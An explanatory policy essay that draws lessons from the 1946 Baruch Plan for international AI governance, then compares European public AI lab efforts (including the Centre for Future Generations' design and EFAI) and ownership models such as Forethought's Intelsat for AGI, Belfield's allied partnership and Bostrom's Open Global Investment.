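In December 1945, four months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The American government asked a group of consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, to draft a plan for the commission. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every activity with military uses, while countries kept peaceful ones such as power plants.

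The consultants didn't believe inspections would be enough. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the episode for lessons about AI, describes two further safeguards. First, the Authority would do its own research, making it a joint laboratory as well as a decision-making body. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) explains that research mattered because an agency that only enforced rules wouldn't know enough to recognise a new threat. Second, the Authority would spread its plants across countries in a "strategic balance", so that no state would gain a decisive advantage if the system collapsed.

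President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch told the commission on 14 June 1946 that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". His speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, kept the core of the consultants' idea. The Authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity, license and inspect the rest, and have the sole right to research atomic explosives.

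Baruch argued that this monopoly would make violations easier to detect. If only the Authority may run a dangerous plant, inspectors who find anyone else running one don't have to work out its purpose. He estimated that another country might need several years to make a bomb from scratch, but only twelve months if it seized one of the Authority's plants. Punishment would therefore have to be quick, and Baruch wanted to deny the great powers their usual right to block it in the Security Council. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said.

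Baruch also specified that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and hand over its know-how only once the control system was working and the penalties were in place. Zaidi and Dafoe stress that the plan called for an early survey of Soviet resources. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its uranium and the state of its research, both unknown to the Americans. The plan required it to reveal both while the United States kept its bombs, factories and bombers and could still back out.

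Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. Countries would outlaw atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass national laws to punish violators, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report of the time held by the National Library of New Zealand. The Security Council veto would stay. The United States found the proposal unacceptable because it would have had to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

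On 30 December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for a report containing Baruch's main points, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Kihss (1946), reporting for the *New York Herald Tribune*, recorded Gromyko's objection that punishment without a veto would undermine the Security Council and contradict the UN Charter. Gromyko accepted that inspectors could take their everyday decisions by majority. The disagreement was therefore narrower than the plan's later reputation suggests, although punishment without a veto was the part of the plan Baruch cared about most.

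The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In March 1947 Gromyko told the Council that atomic bombs had to be destroyed before any treaty, and that unlimited international control would mean unlimited interference in a country's internal affairs, as Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* reported. A history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, calls the Baruch Plan "a dead letter by early 1947". The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

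### Why the plan failed

Baruch's critics thought the veto was the wrong thing to fight over. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, other countries could respond as they liked, including by going to war, and no vote in the Security Council would stop them. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch had made so much of the veto in public that he had little room to compromise.

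Better diplomacy might not have saved the Baruch Plan. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, an article by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, uses cables from Stalin's files to show that he followed the talks closely and in November 1946 approved a proposal for permanent international inspection under the Security Council. But Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Holloway warns against reading his interest in the talks as a wish for agreement. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that "Stalin would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb".

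The Americans weren't eager for an agreement either. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the administration had lost what hope it had of one and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. Many officials believed that the bomb was needed to defend Europe and that the American monopoly would last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought Soviet industry was too backward and Soviet uranium too poor for the Soviets to build a bomb quickly. Their 1949 test surprised most American planners.

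Inspection would have been a problem even if both governments had been sincere. Checks thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where the Soviet atomic sites were, and therefore what to bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan's failure had more than enough causes, and that only very different circumstances could have prevented it. They also caution that this is a single case, and that historians know much more about the American side than the Soviet one.

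### Atomic energy and AI

Summerscales quotes Nic Lewis, a historian at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs: "Are we in September 1945, for AI?" In one respect, today is more like 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, because companies in two rival countries now develop advanced AI. Only the United States had the bomb when Baruch presented his plan in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe think a symmetrical bargain would have been easier to find then if the two sides had been equally strong, so having two competitors in AI could help. But the United States has more computing power than China, and an American government confident in its lead might be as reluctant to give it up as Truman's was.

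An AI treaty would raise almost the same quarrel over who goes first. If it required China to declare its data centres before American companies stopped training larger models, Chinese officials could repeat Wallace's complaint about the two cards. Inspectors inside a data centre might also learn commercial and military secrets. The nuclear deadlock eased when satellites, earthquake sensors and air sampling let countries watch each other from a distance. Observers can spot a large data centre from outside, but they can't tell whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

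AI's commercial value makes it harder to control than nuclear technology. Governments owned and paid for early nuclear technology, and its economic value was uncertain, so a ban on private reactors would have cost few people their income. AI, by contrast, is developed by companies that sell it all over the world. Zaidi and Dafoe add that nuclear weapons eventually lose strategic value, because a country that can always strike back gains little from more bombs. They see no such limit for AI, so the leader would still have a reason to keep advancing.

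The danger was also plainer in 1946, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the recent world war had made radical proposals sound reasonable. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the risk of AI accidents as subtler and more dependent on theory. They doubt that a future technology will necessarily cause visible harm before governments try to control it, so supporters of AI limits may have to win the argument without a disaster to point to.

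In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe contrasted closely guarded nuclear secrets with AI research, which was international and largely public. Leading companies now hold back data and their strongest models, which brings frontier AI closer to the secrecy of nuclear research, although published weights still spread freely. In the 1940s, the American public focused on a single "atomic secret" that spies might steal, while scientists tried to explain that the basic physics was already public and that industrial capacity mattered more. Chips play a role in AI today similar to that of industrial capacity then.

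Uranium was supposed to be the bottleneck because, as the historian Alex Wellerstein puts it in Summerscales' article, no amount of knowledge could make a bomb without it. By the 1950s prospectors had found much more uranium than the consultants expected, and owning all the mines was no longer practical. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites but doesn't own the world's nuclear material. Advanced chips look easier to control because they can't be mined and few companies can make them. But developers need fewer chips every year to reach the same performance, so a treaty with a compute threshold would have to keep lowering it, which would bring more ordinary companies under the rules. Baruch foresaw a similar problem and wanted the Authority to keep re-examining the line between dangerous and harmless activities.

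Baruch's twelve months of warning would be harder to reproduce with AI. A government that seized a nuclear plant still had to make the material and build a bomb, but one that stole a frontier model's weights would need only enough chips to run it and could start the same day. Punishment, the part of the plan Baruch fought hardest for, would come too late to stop the model's use, so an international AI project would have to rely much more on preventing the theft.

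## Money, computing power and staff

A joint lab that studies companies' models needs experts and a modest number of chips. A lab that trains frontier models has to buy much the same things as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in similar quantities, and hire from the same small group of engineers. By December 2026 no group of governments had bought and hired on that scale. Europe had gone furthest, with a costed design from 2024 and a lab launched by seven governments in Paris that was far smaller than the design.

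### A design for €30–35 billion

In her 2024 programme for a second term as president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources, "similar to the approach taken with CERN". *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, estimates that a serious version would need €30–35 billion over three years to secure computing power that could compete with the American companies'. The Centre for Future Generations, which published that estimate, gave the same figure in its 2025 blueprint as the cost of setting up the whole institution over its first three years. Both estimates come to €10–12 billion a year, and spending would continue after the third year. The EU, member countries and private partners would provide most of the money, and the lab would earn some by licensing technology and renting out computing capacity.

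The sum looks less extravagant given the size of the gap it was meant to close. In 2024 the EU's eight EuroHPC supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips between them, mostly of an older generation, while Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of that year. EuroHPC also spreads its money over many sites. Juijn and colleagues estimated that any one of its machines could acquire at most about 5,000 of Nvidia's new GB200 "superchips", each of which contains two AI processors, whereas Google had ordered 400,000.

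As a remedy, they proposed putting all the researchers at a single "talent hub" and the chips in one to five separate computing centres. Unlike CERN's physicists, who have to gather where the accelerator is, AI researchers can use a data centre in another country, so the lab could put its staff in a city where they want to live and its machines where electricity is plentiful.

The design's budget seems about right for its purpose, judging by later European prices. *La coordination européenne de l'IA* (Demur, 2025) puts the cost of each of the Commission's planned gigafactories at about €4–5 billion, so the budget would pay for six to eight of them if the lab bought nothing else.

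The European lab's budget was drawn up for the competition of 2024. OpenAI's $50 billion for compute in 2026 alone is more than the lab would have spent in three years. Governments that adopted the design today would have to raise the budget considerably or accept being some way behind the leaders.

### Staff, leadership and security

Europe trains many AI researchers but loses a good share of them. Juijn and colleagues reported that it produces 12% of top-tier AI undergraduates, compared with 18% for the United States. Of the AI researchers who attended graduate school in Europe, 71% still work there and more than 13% have left for the United States. Retention is probably worse among the very best, since companies such as Google DeepMind offer them millions of dollars in shares.

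A non-profit cannot offer shares, but it can still pay well because salaries cost little compared with chips. A thousand researchers at €500,000 a year each, including overheads, would cost €500 million, or about 5% of the design's annual budget. To attract people, the lab would also have to offer them freedom to choose their research and enough computing power to carry it out, which few European universities can match.

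The Centre for Future Generations proposes combining permanent in-house teams with programme directors who, like those at ARPA, the American defence research agency, would have wide freedom to fund and steer teams in universities and companies. In-house teams suit sensitive work and quick exchanges of ideas, while the directors can draw on people who would not move to a new institute.

*Frontier AI initiative*, the Centre for Future Generations' commentary on a French and German plan for such a lab, recommends a director who has technical credibility and can keep the support of a dozen ministries. These abilities seldom go together. The commentary also advises against making decisions by consensus. It offers Matt Clifford, who led the founding of Britain's AI Safety Institute, as a partial template. The comparison is limited because Clifford's institute answered to one government and was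 set up to test models, a far smaller undertaking than building them.

The analogy with CERN is most misleading on security. The Centre for Future Generations expects a successful lab to attract spies and thieves, and wants strong cybersecurity and close oversight of research with military uses. It also recommends teams of mixed nationality, citing CERN, whose researchers come from more than 100 countries. CERN can be that open because it has no secrets to protect. A lab that held frontier model weights would have to decide which member countries' citizens could see them, and excluding a country's citizens would weaken that country's reason to fund the lab. Juijn and colleagues propose rigorous screening of private investors. They also propose openness where it is responsible and secrecy where it is necessary, which is sensible but leaves the hardest cases to whoever runs the lab.

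### Data centres instead of a laboratory

In February 2025 the Commission announced InvestAI, a €200 billion plan to combine public and private investment, mainly in computing power. Some of this was money the EU already had. Mobile World Live's *EC bets big on AI with €200B investment plan* reported that the initial financing would come from existing EU programmes, and that member states could add money from their regional development budgets.

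Von der Leyen said the plan would let all European scientists and companies, "not just the biggest", develop very large models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said it would enable "AI entrepreneurs to innovate and scale up", according to the European Commission (2025). A start-up founder or a physicist could benefit from the plan without joining a laboratory.

This is the core of the complaint that the EU's plans are not a CERN for AI. The Centre for Future Generations had already made the same complaint about the AI Factories, the smaller public computing centres that came before the gigafactories. It argued that they help start-ups and academics but are too small and scattered for frontier work, have no research strategy of their own, and have governance that was not designed for increasingly autonomous AI. Gigafactories address only the first of these objections. The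 Commission could reply that Europe has plenty of researchers with ideas but too few chips, so chips should come first, which is reasonable if a lab follows.

Progress on the gigafactories has also been slow. By December 2025 companies and other bodies had expressed non-binding interest in building gigafactories worth more than €230 billion over three to five years, according to Agence Europe's *Commission joins forces with EIB to make first artificial intelligence gigafactories reality*. The call for bids came in 2026 and offered €10 billion of public money for seven sites, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*. Bidding closed on 12 November, the Commission expects to name winners in early 2027, and the selected sites should be working within 18 months of the contracts being signed. Most will probably open in 2028, three years after the announcement.

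Adding up these sums risks double counting, since EU money, national money, loans and private pledges overlap. *From Frameworks to Factories* (Warso and Keseru, 2026), a study of how the EU funds AI, discusses the difficulties of analysing data on computing infrastructure and private investment.

Europe has only about 5% of the world's AI data-centre capacity. A group that includes the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and the former commissioner Margrethe Vestager wants to raise that share to 15% by 2030, according to Stanciuc (2026), *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year*. If the world total only doubled by then, Europe would need six times its current capacity.

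Several smaller projects have a clearer purpose than the gigafactories. The Domyn consortium's project, EUROPA, is to build one multilingual model. Because companies lead the work, it resembles a public contract more than a joint lab. Germany has put €125 million into its Next Frontier AI programme, according to TechCentral.ie's *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (2026). The German government alone funds and oversees the programme. Its federal innovation agency, SPRIND, runs it and aims to create new frontier laboratories in Europe.

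Current AI, a non-profit launched in the same week as InvestAI, has broader backing but a different aim. Eleven governments supported it at its launch, including France, Germany, Finland, Slovakia and Switzerland (Euronews, 2025). Its founder, Martin Tisné, promised a shift towards "open, people-first technologies" that would improve access to jobs, health care and education. This aim is close to the public-goods mandate, so chip counts are a poor way to judge the organisation.

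### The European Future AI Initiative

In November 2025, France, Germany and the European Commission announced the nearest thing to a joint lab, the European Frontier AI Initiative. They intended this public-private non-profit to be the best funded of its kind in the world. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*, based on an internal document, that by January the initiative had the support of 30 leading researchers and was due to launch in late March.

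On 2 December 2026, the governments launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Its similar name, same three sponsors and same non-profit form suggest that it is the earlier plan, launched eight months late and with more members. If training costs kept growing 3.5-fold a year, the largest training runs became more than twice as expensive during those eight months.

Seven states back EFAI: Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. The French presidency's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes them as working with the Commission to pool public computing capacity and private investment. Libnanews gives the fullest account of how this is supposed to work.

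The states are preparing a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form that lets several EU countries run digital projects together, to hold their shared computing capacity. Each country will join through its own national procedure, and the consortium will be open to other countries. The laboratory will be a separate non-profit European company, with the consortium as a shareholder. It will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them.

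Private partners have pledged €800 million over five years. They include AMD, an American chip designer, and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*, a Polish newspaper report, attributes the whole sum to these two. Part of the pledge will be computing time and engineering help, and the founders have not said how much will be cash. The Élysée values the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion.

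The seven states are also studying whether to contribute 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years by reserving time on public machines. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of a graphics processing unit, the type of chip that does most AI work. The governments have not said which machines they would use or how much time each country would give.

An advisory committee will help choose the director, the first research topics and the rules for sharing public resources. Its members include Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck network in Germany and Piotr Sankowski, who heads the Polish research institute IDEAS. Operations should begin in the second quarter of 2027, when the organisers also expect to name more contributors. Until then, the lab has no director, neither of the two bodies legally exists, and the computing time is only planned.

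A thousand researchers at €500,000 each would cost three times what the private partners will give in a year, even if all of it were cash. If half is cash, it would pay for about 160 researchers and nothing else. The lab may find more money before it opens, but on present figures it will be a medium-sized institute.

AMD's role is awkward because European governments justify the project by their dependence on foreign technology. Europe has little choice for now, since the most capable AI chips are American designs. The Commission has also signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm for the gigafactories. The US government could still restrict a European lab through its suppliers.

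### What 100 million GPU-hours would buy

One hundred million GPU-hours would keep about 11,400 chips running nonstop for a year. LUMI, a Finnish supercomputer that was among EuroHPC's largest in 2024, had 11,912 AI chips. The seven governments would in effect be giving the lab full-time use of a machine that size, while climate scientists and medical researchers want time on the same public systems. That may be why the offer is still under study.

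EFAI's computing allowance is very small by the standards of the AI industry. It is barely larger than the limit of about 5,000 superchips (10,000 processors) per EuroHPC machine, which Juijn and colleagues cited in 2024 to show how far behind Europe was. If EFAI's chips were H100s, they would be less than 1% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

With 11,400 of the chips that Nvidia was introducing in 2024, the lab could still train a model on the scale of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. GPT-4 ran on a cluster equivalent to between 2,000 and 5,000 of those chips.

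A current frontier model is another matter. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format that developers commonly use for training. At that speed, 100 million hours come to:

10^15 × 3,600 seconds × 10^8 hours = 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP

Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Real runs also reach well below the chips' theoretical maximum, often half or less. A whole year's allowance on H100s would therefore not be enough to train one Grok 4, even if none of it went to the experiments that precede such a run. Newer chips are several times faster and might make one possible. But the allowance would stay flat for five years, and if the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would be 625 times bigger in the fifth year than in the first.

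A block of time on one large machine with identical chips would be more useful to the lab than the same number of hours split among several machines. Large training runs need thousands of identical chips in one place with fast connections between them. EuroHPC's machines in 2024 used three different models of AI chip, from AMD and Nvidia, and software tuned for one runs poorly on another until engineers adapt it. If the states supplied the time in small portions across several countries, the lab could run many modest experiments but no big one. The AI Factory that will succeed LUMI, due in 2027, uses a single AMD design and costs €387.8 million, according to Rißka's *LUMI AI Factory*.

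Public computing time could also be worth more than the private pledges. Renting these GPUs at a plausible price of €2 per GPU-hour would cost the lab €200 million a year, while the private pledges are worth €160 million a year. More than half of the budget would therefore probably come from computing time that governments have not yet promised.

| | Money | Computing power | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
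| Centre for Future Generations' design | €30–35 billion | Enough to compete with the leading companies, at one to five sites | First three years |
| EU gigafactories | €10 billion of public money, plus private investment | Seven sites, open to many users | Most likely from 2028 |
| EFAI | Over €1 billion, partly in kind | About 11,400 GPUs all year, under study | From the second quarter of 2027 |
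| OpenAI, for comparison | About $50 billion for compute in 2026 | Equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 | Already running |

### New methods instead of scale

Supporters of a European lab respond to these figures by arguing that it shouldn't try to compete on size. EFAI's founders want to work on models of the physical world, new learning methods, simulation and tools that speed up science. A model of the physical world predicts, for example, how a scene will change after someone pushes an object, whereas a chatbot predicts text. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes the lab as working on frontier models, but the stated programme looks more like a search for successors to current models.

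In early 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had produced a strong model with comparatively few resources, the Centre for Future Generations argued that the richest developer would not necessarily win. It said that progress depended less than before on training with huge quantities of human writing and more on rewarding models for good answers and giving them time to reason, and that newcomers could contribute to both.

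Commercial labs have to "release or perish", in the words of the Centre for Future Generations, so they have less reason to spend years on an approach that may fail. A non-profit could take that risk and hand over any approach that worked once private investors were ready to pay for it. EFAI has adopted much the same division of labour and is meant for projects too big for a university team and too far from a product for most investors.

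This argument has some merit, but the DeepSeek example is weaker than it looked in 2025. Chinese developers have stayed close behind the American leaders without overtaking them, and both of the techniques that were supposed to favour newcomers have turned out to need a lot of compute. Inventing methods is also expensive, as OpenAI's heavy spending on experiments suggests, because researchers have to try many ideas at a scale large enough to tell which ones work. Juijn and colleagues noted a version of this in 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, which was about as good as the original GPT-4 and 100 to 200 times cheaper to use, but which OpenAI could make only after building GPT-4.

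Companies do some long-term science themselves. For example, DeepMind built AlphaFold while Google owned it. A public lab would have the advantage only in fields where no rich company sees a future market, and it is not clear that physical-world models, which robots need, are such a field.

The greater difficulty is deciding how to share discoveries. EFAI's founders say they want open science, but if the lab published a better way to train models, OpenAI and Google could apply it within weeks on a hundred times as many chips. This would advance safety, since a technique that makes models more reliable does most good when the largest developers use it. It would also largely defeat the aim of European independence, because Europeans would end up buying technology based on their own invention from American companies. Keeping the best results secret or licensing them would protect Europe's position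 but shut out many of the universities the project is supposed to help. The founders have not yet decided what licences will cover the lab's results, its models or their weights.

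## Who owns the project and who builds the models

EFAI's founders could put off the question of ownership because the lab has not yet made anything to own. Governments paying for an AGI project would want to know in advance who gets the profits and who controls the model. Three proposals give detailed answers. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out who would hold shares in an "Intelsat for AGI". Belfield's allied partnership is closer to a joint weapons programme. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes leaving the work to private companies and letting people and governments everywhere buy shares in them.

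| | Intelsat for AGI | Allied partnership | Open Global Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Member governments, companies, individuals | Allied governments, technology companies, large investors | Private and state investors |
| Who owns it | US 52%, other founders 15%, countries in good standing 10%, later buyers 23% | No fixed split | Whoever buys shares |
| Who builds the models | One or more companies under contract | Companies as partners, on a shared cluster | The company itself |
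| Who gets the profit | All shareholders, including countries in good standing | Whatever partners negotiate before joining | Shareholders, after tax |
| Who can use the models | Members, and countries in good standing for a fee | Participating countries | Customers, within limits set by the host government |

### Intelsat for AGI

Under Forethought's proposal, the United States would hold 52% of the project's equity. The eight other founders, a group of close allies and chip-making countries, would share 15%. Countries in good standing, which follow the project's rules without joining it, would receive 10%. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other governments, companies and individuals to pay for successive training runs. Only countries could vote, in proportion to their equity, so the United States could decide most questions alone.

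Founders would invest in proportion to their equity. Countries in good standing would get theirs free, so the other shareholders would have to cover the cost. Suppose the project needed $1 trillion, which is what Forethought expects the largest training run to cost by the end of the decade if trends continue. Once the project had sold every share, the bill would be roughly:

- United States: 52/90 × $1 trillion = $578 billion
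- Other founders: 15/90 × $1 trillion = $167 billion
- Later buyers: 23/90 × $1 trillion = $256 billion

The eight smaller founders would pay about $21 billion each on average. The United States would pay more of the early cost, because its share of the funding would be 52/67, or 78%, until the project sold some of the 23%.

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the models. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought hopes this would attract the companies and put the project far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous points. The project would own the resulting models and other intellectual property, and could transfer the rights to a company only by a special majority vote.

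The allies' shares would be of little use if the American government seized the computers. Forethought therefore proposes putting half the data centres in founding countries other than the United States and giving the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches that could shut the computers down. The project would also encrypt the model weights and distribute the parts among the nine founders, at least six of whom would have to agree to decrypt them. Forethought concedes that the United States might refuse the kill switches, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. A model normally has to be decrypted to run, so encryption would protect a stored copy much better than one in use.

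These terms would be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent ones within five years of AGI's development or by 2045, whichever came first, so they might still be bargaining after AGI existed.

The proposal's author calls it work in progress, has no current plans to take it further, and considers the specifics "almost certainly off-base". The author has become more hesitant about an international project since writing the proposal, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI systems do what people intend. The percentages are a guess at what the United States might accept, and nobody has negotiated or modelled them.

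### An allied partnership

Belfield compares his partnership to the programme that developed the F-35 fighter. Lockheed Martin leads the work, with subcontractors in several allied countries. Governments join at one of three tiers, which differ in how much they pay, how much technology they receive, which contracts their companies can bid for and how early they get the aircraft. The United States leads the programme and benefits most. Belfield acknowledges that the F-35 is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

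His plan has five phases:

1. Allied governments agree on funding, partners and a site. They promise to buy the next generation of AI chips, because companies will already have ordered the current one.
2. The partnership builds a computing cluster and trains a frontier model as a pilot, with risk assessments and tests throughout.
3. If the pilot succeeds, the members buy newer chips and train a larger model. They would face the same decision every one to two years.
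4. The remaining company and national projects join. Chip makers sell their best products to the partnership first, perhaps eventually to nobody else, and other developers get them a generation later.
5. The partnership negotiates with adversaries, chiefly China, which would not be members but might be allowed to monitor its work.

The gradual approach is the plan's main strength. CERN built its accelerators one at a time, and governments could likewise stop after a failed pilot, before committing the full sum. The fourth phase is a much bigger step. Belfield says it would not ban private training, but for a company that needs the newest chips to compete, the effect would be almost the same as a ban.

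The partnership could run the models centrally and give members access through an API, which lets other software send requests to a model. It could also transfer the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each country, which would adapt the model and sell access themselves. Belfield compares this to a uranium enrichment plant that supplies fuel to power stations while inspectors check that nobody diverts it. Licensing would give members more independence, but each licensee would be another place where a thief could steal the weights.

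Belfield doesn't specify who would own what. He expects the American government to make the decisions after consulting its partners. Partners could negotiate terms before joining, and could later object or leave. An ally that had already helped pay for a cluster on American soil, guarded by American security services, would have little leverage in threatening to leave. Belfield ranks the partnership above both a private and a national project on five of seven criteria, but below both on feasibility.

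Belfield's proposed partnership has probably become less feasible since he wrote the paper in 2024. He already thought that nationalising the leading companies would cost trillions, which is one reason he prefers a partnership. In March 2026 OpenAI was heading towards a valuation of $852 billion, and SpaceX was worth $1.25 trillion after merging with Elon Musk's xAI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic expected to be worth $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares in November. The three valuations total about $3.6 trillion, though much of SpaceX's value comes from rockets and satellites. The partnership wouldn't need to buy the companies, but it would have to offer their owners something comparable to what they would give up.

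### Open Global Investment

Bostrom's model needs the least change from the present. Companies develop AGI under government regulation, and investors around the world, including foreign governments, can buy their shares. The host government, most likely the American one, can block unsafe products and insist on vetting staff. In return, it promises not to nationalise the companies, impose punitive taxes on them or make foreigners sell their shares. The model has one version with several competing companies and another with a single "AGI Corp", which governments help with subsidies and rules that hold back its competitors.

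Bostrom separates the right to profit from the right to vote. In his example, anyone could buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class B shares would carry ten votes and Class C shares a thousand, and the company could reserve both for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, could also buy shares, with each country limited to perhaps 20%.

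Bostrom mainly argues that property law is more dependable than a new treaty. The United States cut Britain off from atomic technology in 1946, although Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in writing to continue their cooperation after the war. Congress can override even a ratified treaty with a later law, which leaves the other country without a remedy in American courts. But foreign shareholders can sue under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to compensate people whose property it takes. Bostrom acknowledges that the United States has frozen or seized foreign assets during security crises. His guarantee is therefore weakest for rivals such as China, which are the investors he hopes to reassure.

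He also argues that open investment would be fairer than a purely American project, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and approaches 1 when one person owns everything. If a fraction *p* of the world's people own everything in equal parts, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so a project that belonged to them alone would score 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates the figure for worldwide share ownership at 0.90–0.92, which is only slightly more equal. The comparison leaves out Intelsat for AGI, which would give a tenth of its equity to countries that paid nothing. He accepts that other countries might prefer that model because the United States would not tax their profits.

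Algon (2025), in *Open Global Investment*, estimates that Bostrom's model would take months to set up, compared with years for one based on CERN or Intelsat. Algon also reports that some critics doubt any government, including the American one, can credibly promise to leave such valuable companies alone. Others object that the model does not address misuse or AI that escapes human control. Bostrom replies that governments could add rules for most of these problems, though a pause in AI development would need a different proposal.

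Another objection is that the model rewards founders and early investors for making the world more dangerous. Wei Dai, who makes this argument, turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic because he feared it would increase the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom answers that society shouldn't retroactively confiscate money people made under the existing rules. He would accept higher taxes on the largest fortunes, such as an extra ten percentage points on incomes above $1 trillion, as long as the rates stayed well below 100%. Such taxes would reduce the reward Dai objects to but leave most of it in place.

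### How open the shares are

Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 was a practical test of Bostrom's idea. It covered only about 6% of the company, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Small investors could take part in the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, Britain and nine other European countries. India was not included, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO country-wise broker list across markets*, but Indians could buy shares once trading began. Missing the initial offer is a minor disadvantage, so the chance to profit was fairly open to anyone with savings.

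Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share, held by a company belonging to the seven co-founders, that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no right to profit. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors, and the general vote decides the other three. The founders can therefore fill those three seats even if every other shareholder opposes them.

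A foreign government that bought a fifth of Anthropic's ordinary shares could not elect a director. Amazon and Google, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company in shares without general voting rights, cannot elect one either. The founders' control can lapse after most of them have gone, but removing the trust's power over the board would still take 85% of all Class A shares, according to The Business Times. Shareholders from rival countries would have almost no say in how Anthropic develops AGI, although Bostrom expected such shareholders to have at least some say in how companies do so.

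Anthropic uses this arrangement to protect its public mission from investors who might prefer faster profits. The structure excludes hostile foreign governments as well as well-meaning ones, and it also helps the company resist its own government. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it usually reserves for companies with ties to adversaries. A California judge called the administration's action unlawful retaliation in August, but in September a divided appeals court upheld a separate designation. American law gave the company some protection, as Bostrom would expect, but not enough to reassure an investor whose own government was on bad terms with the United States.

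### What countries outside the project would get

Most countries would not found any of these projects, and many could not afford a meaningful stake. Benefit sharing means giving them some of the gains anyway, for fairness and to reduce the risk of theft and racing. To be in good standing under Forethought's plan, a country would have to refrain from cyberattacks and other aggression against members, and verifiably stay out of unauthorised frontier training.

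In return, the country would receive part of the profits and the right to buy API access to models that the project chose to release. It could also trade in AI products and would get a "fair share" of any resources that AI made newly valuable, though the draft treaty doesn't define a fair share. Members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty or to persecute people on its territory. Countries that broke the rules would lose these benefits and be cut off from AI-related trade. Full members would get a return proportional to their investment, influence over decisions, and the right to buy frontier chips.

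The profit share would come from two pools, each with 5% of the equity. The first is split equally between qualifying countries, and the second according to population. Suppose that 150 countries with a total of 5 billion people qualify. One with 50 million people, somewhat smaller than Kenya, would receive:

- Equal pool: 5% ÷ 150 = 0.033%
- Population pool: 5% × (50 million ÷ 5 billion) = 0.05%
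- Total: about 0.083% of the equity

If the project paid out $100 billion in a year, a country of 50 million people would get $83 million, or about $1.67 per person. A country of 500,000 would get $34 million, or $68 per person, almost all of it from the equal pool. India would get the most money, about $1.5 billion, but only around $1 per person. Because the pools are a fixed size, each new country would reduce everyone else's payment. If China qualified, the share of the country of 50 million would fall from 0.083% to about 0.072%.

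Even these modest sums depend on the project making a profit. The Business Times reported that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. A project with similar results would have had no profit to distribute, and one paying for much larger training runs might go years without any.

A country that relies on foreign AI would probably value guaranteed access more than the dividends. But Forethought would let members decide which models to release and when, and who was in good standing. A country that depended on the project for its AI could lose access because of a decision it had no part in.

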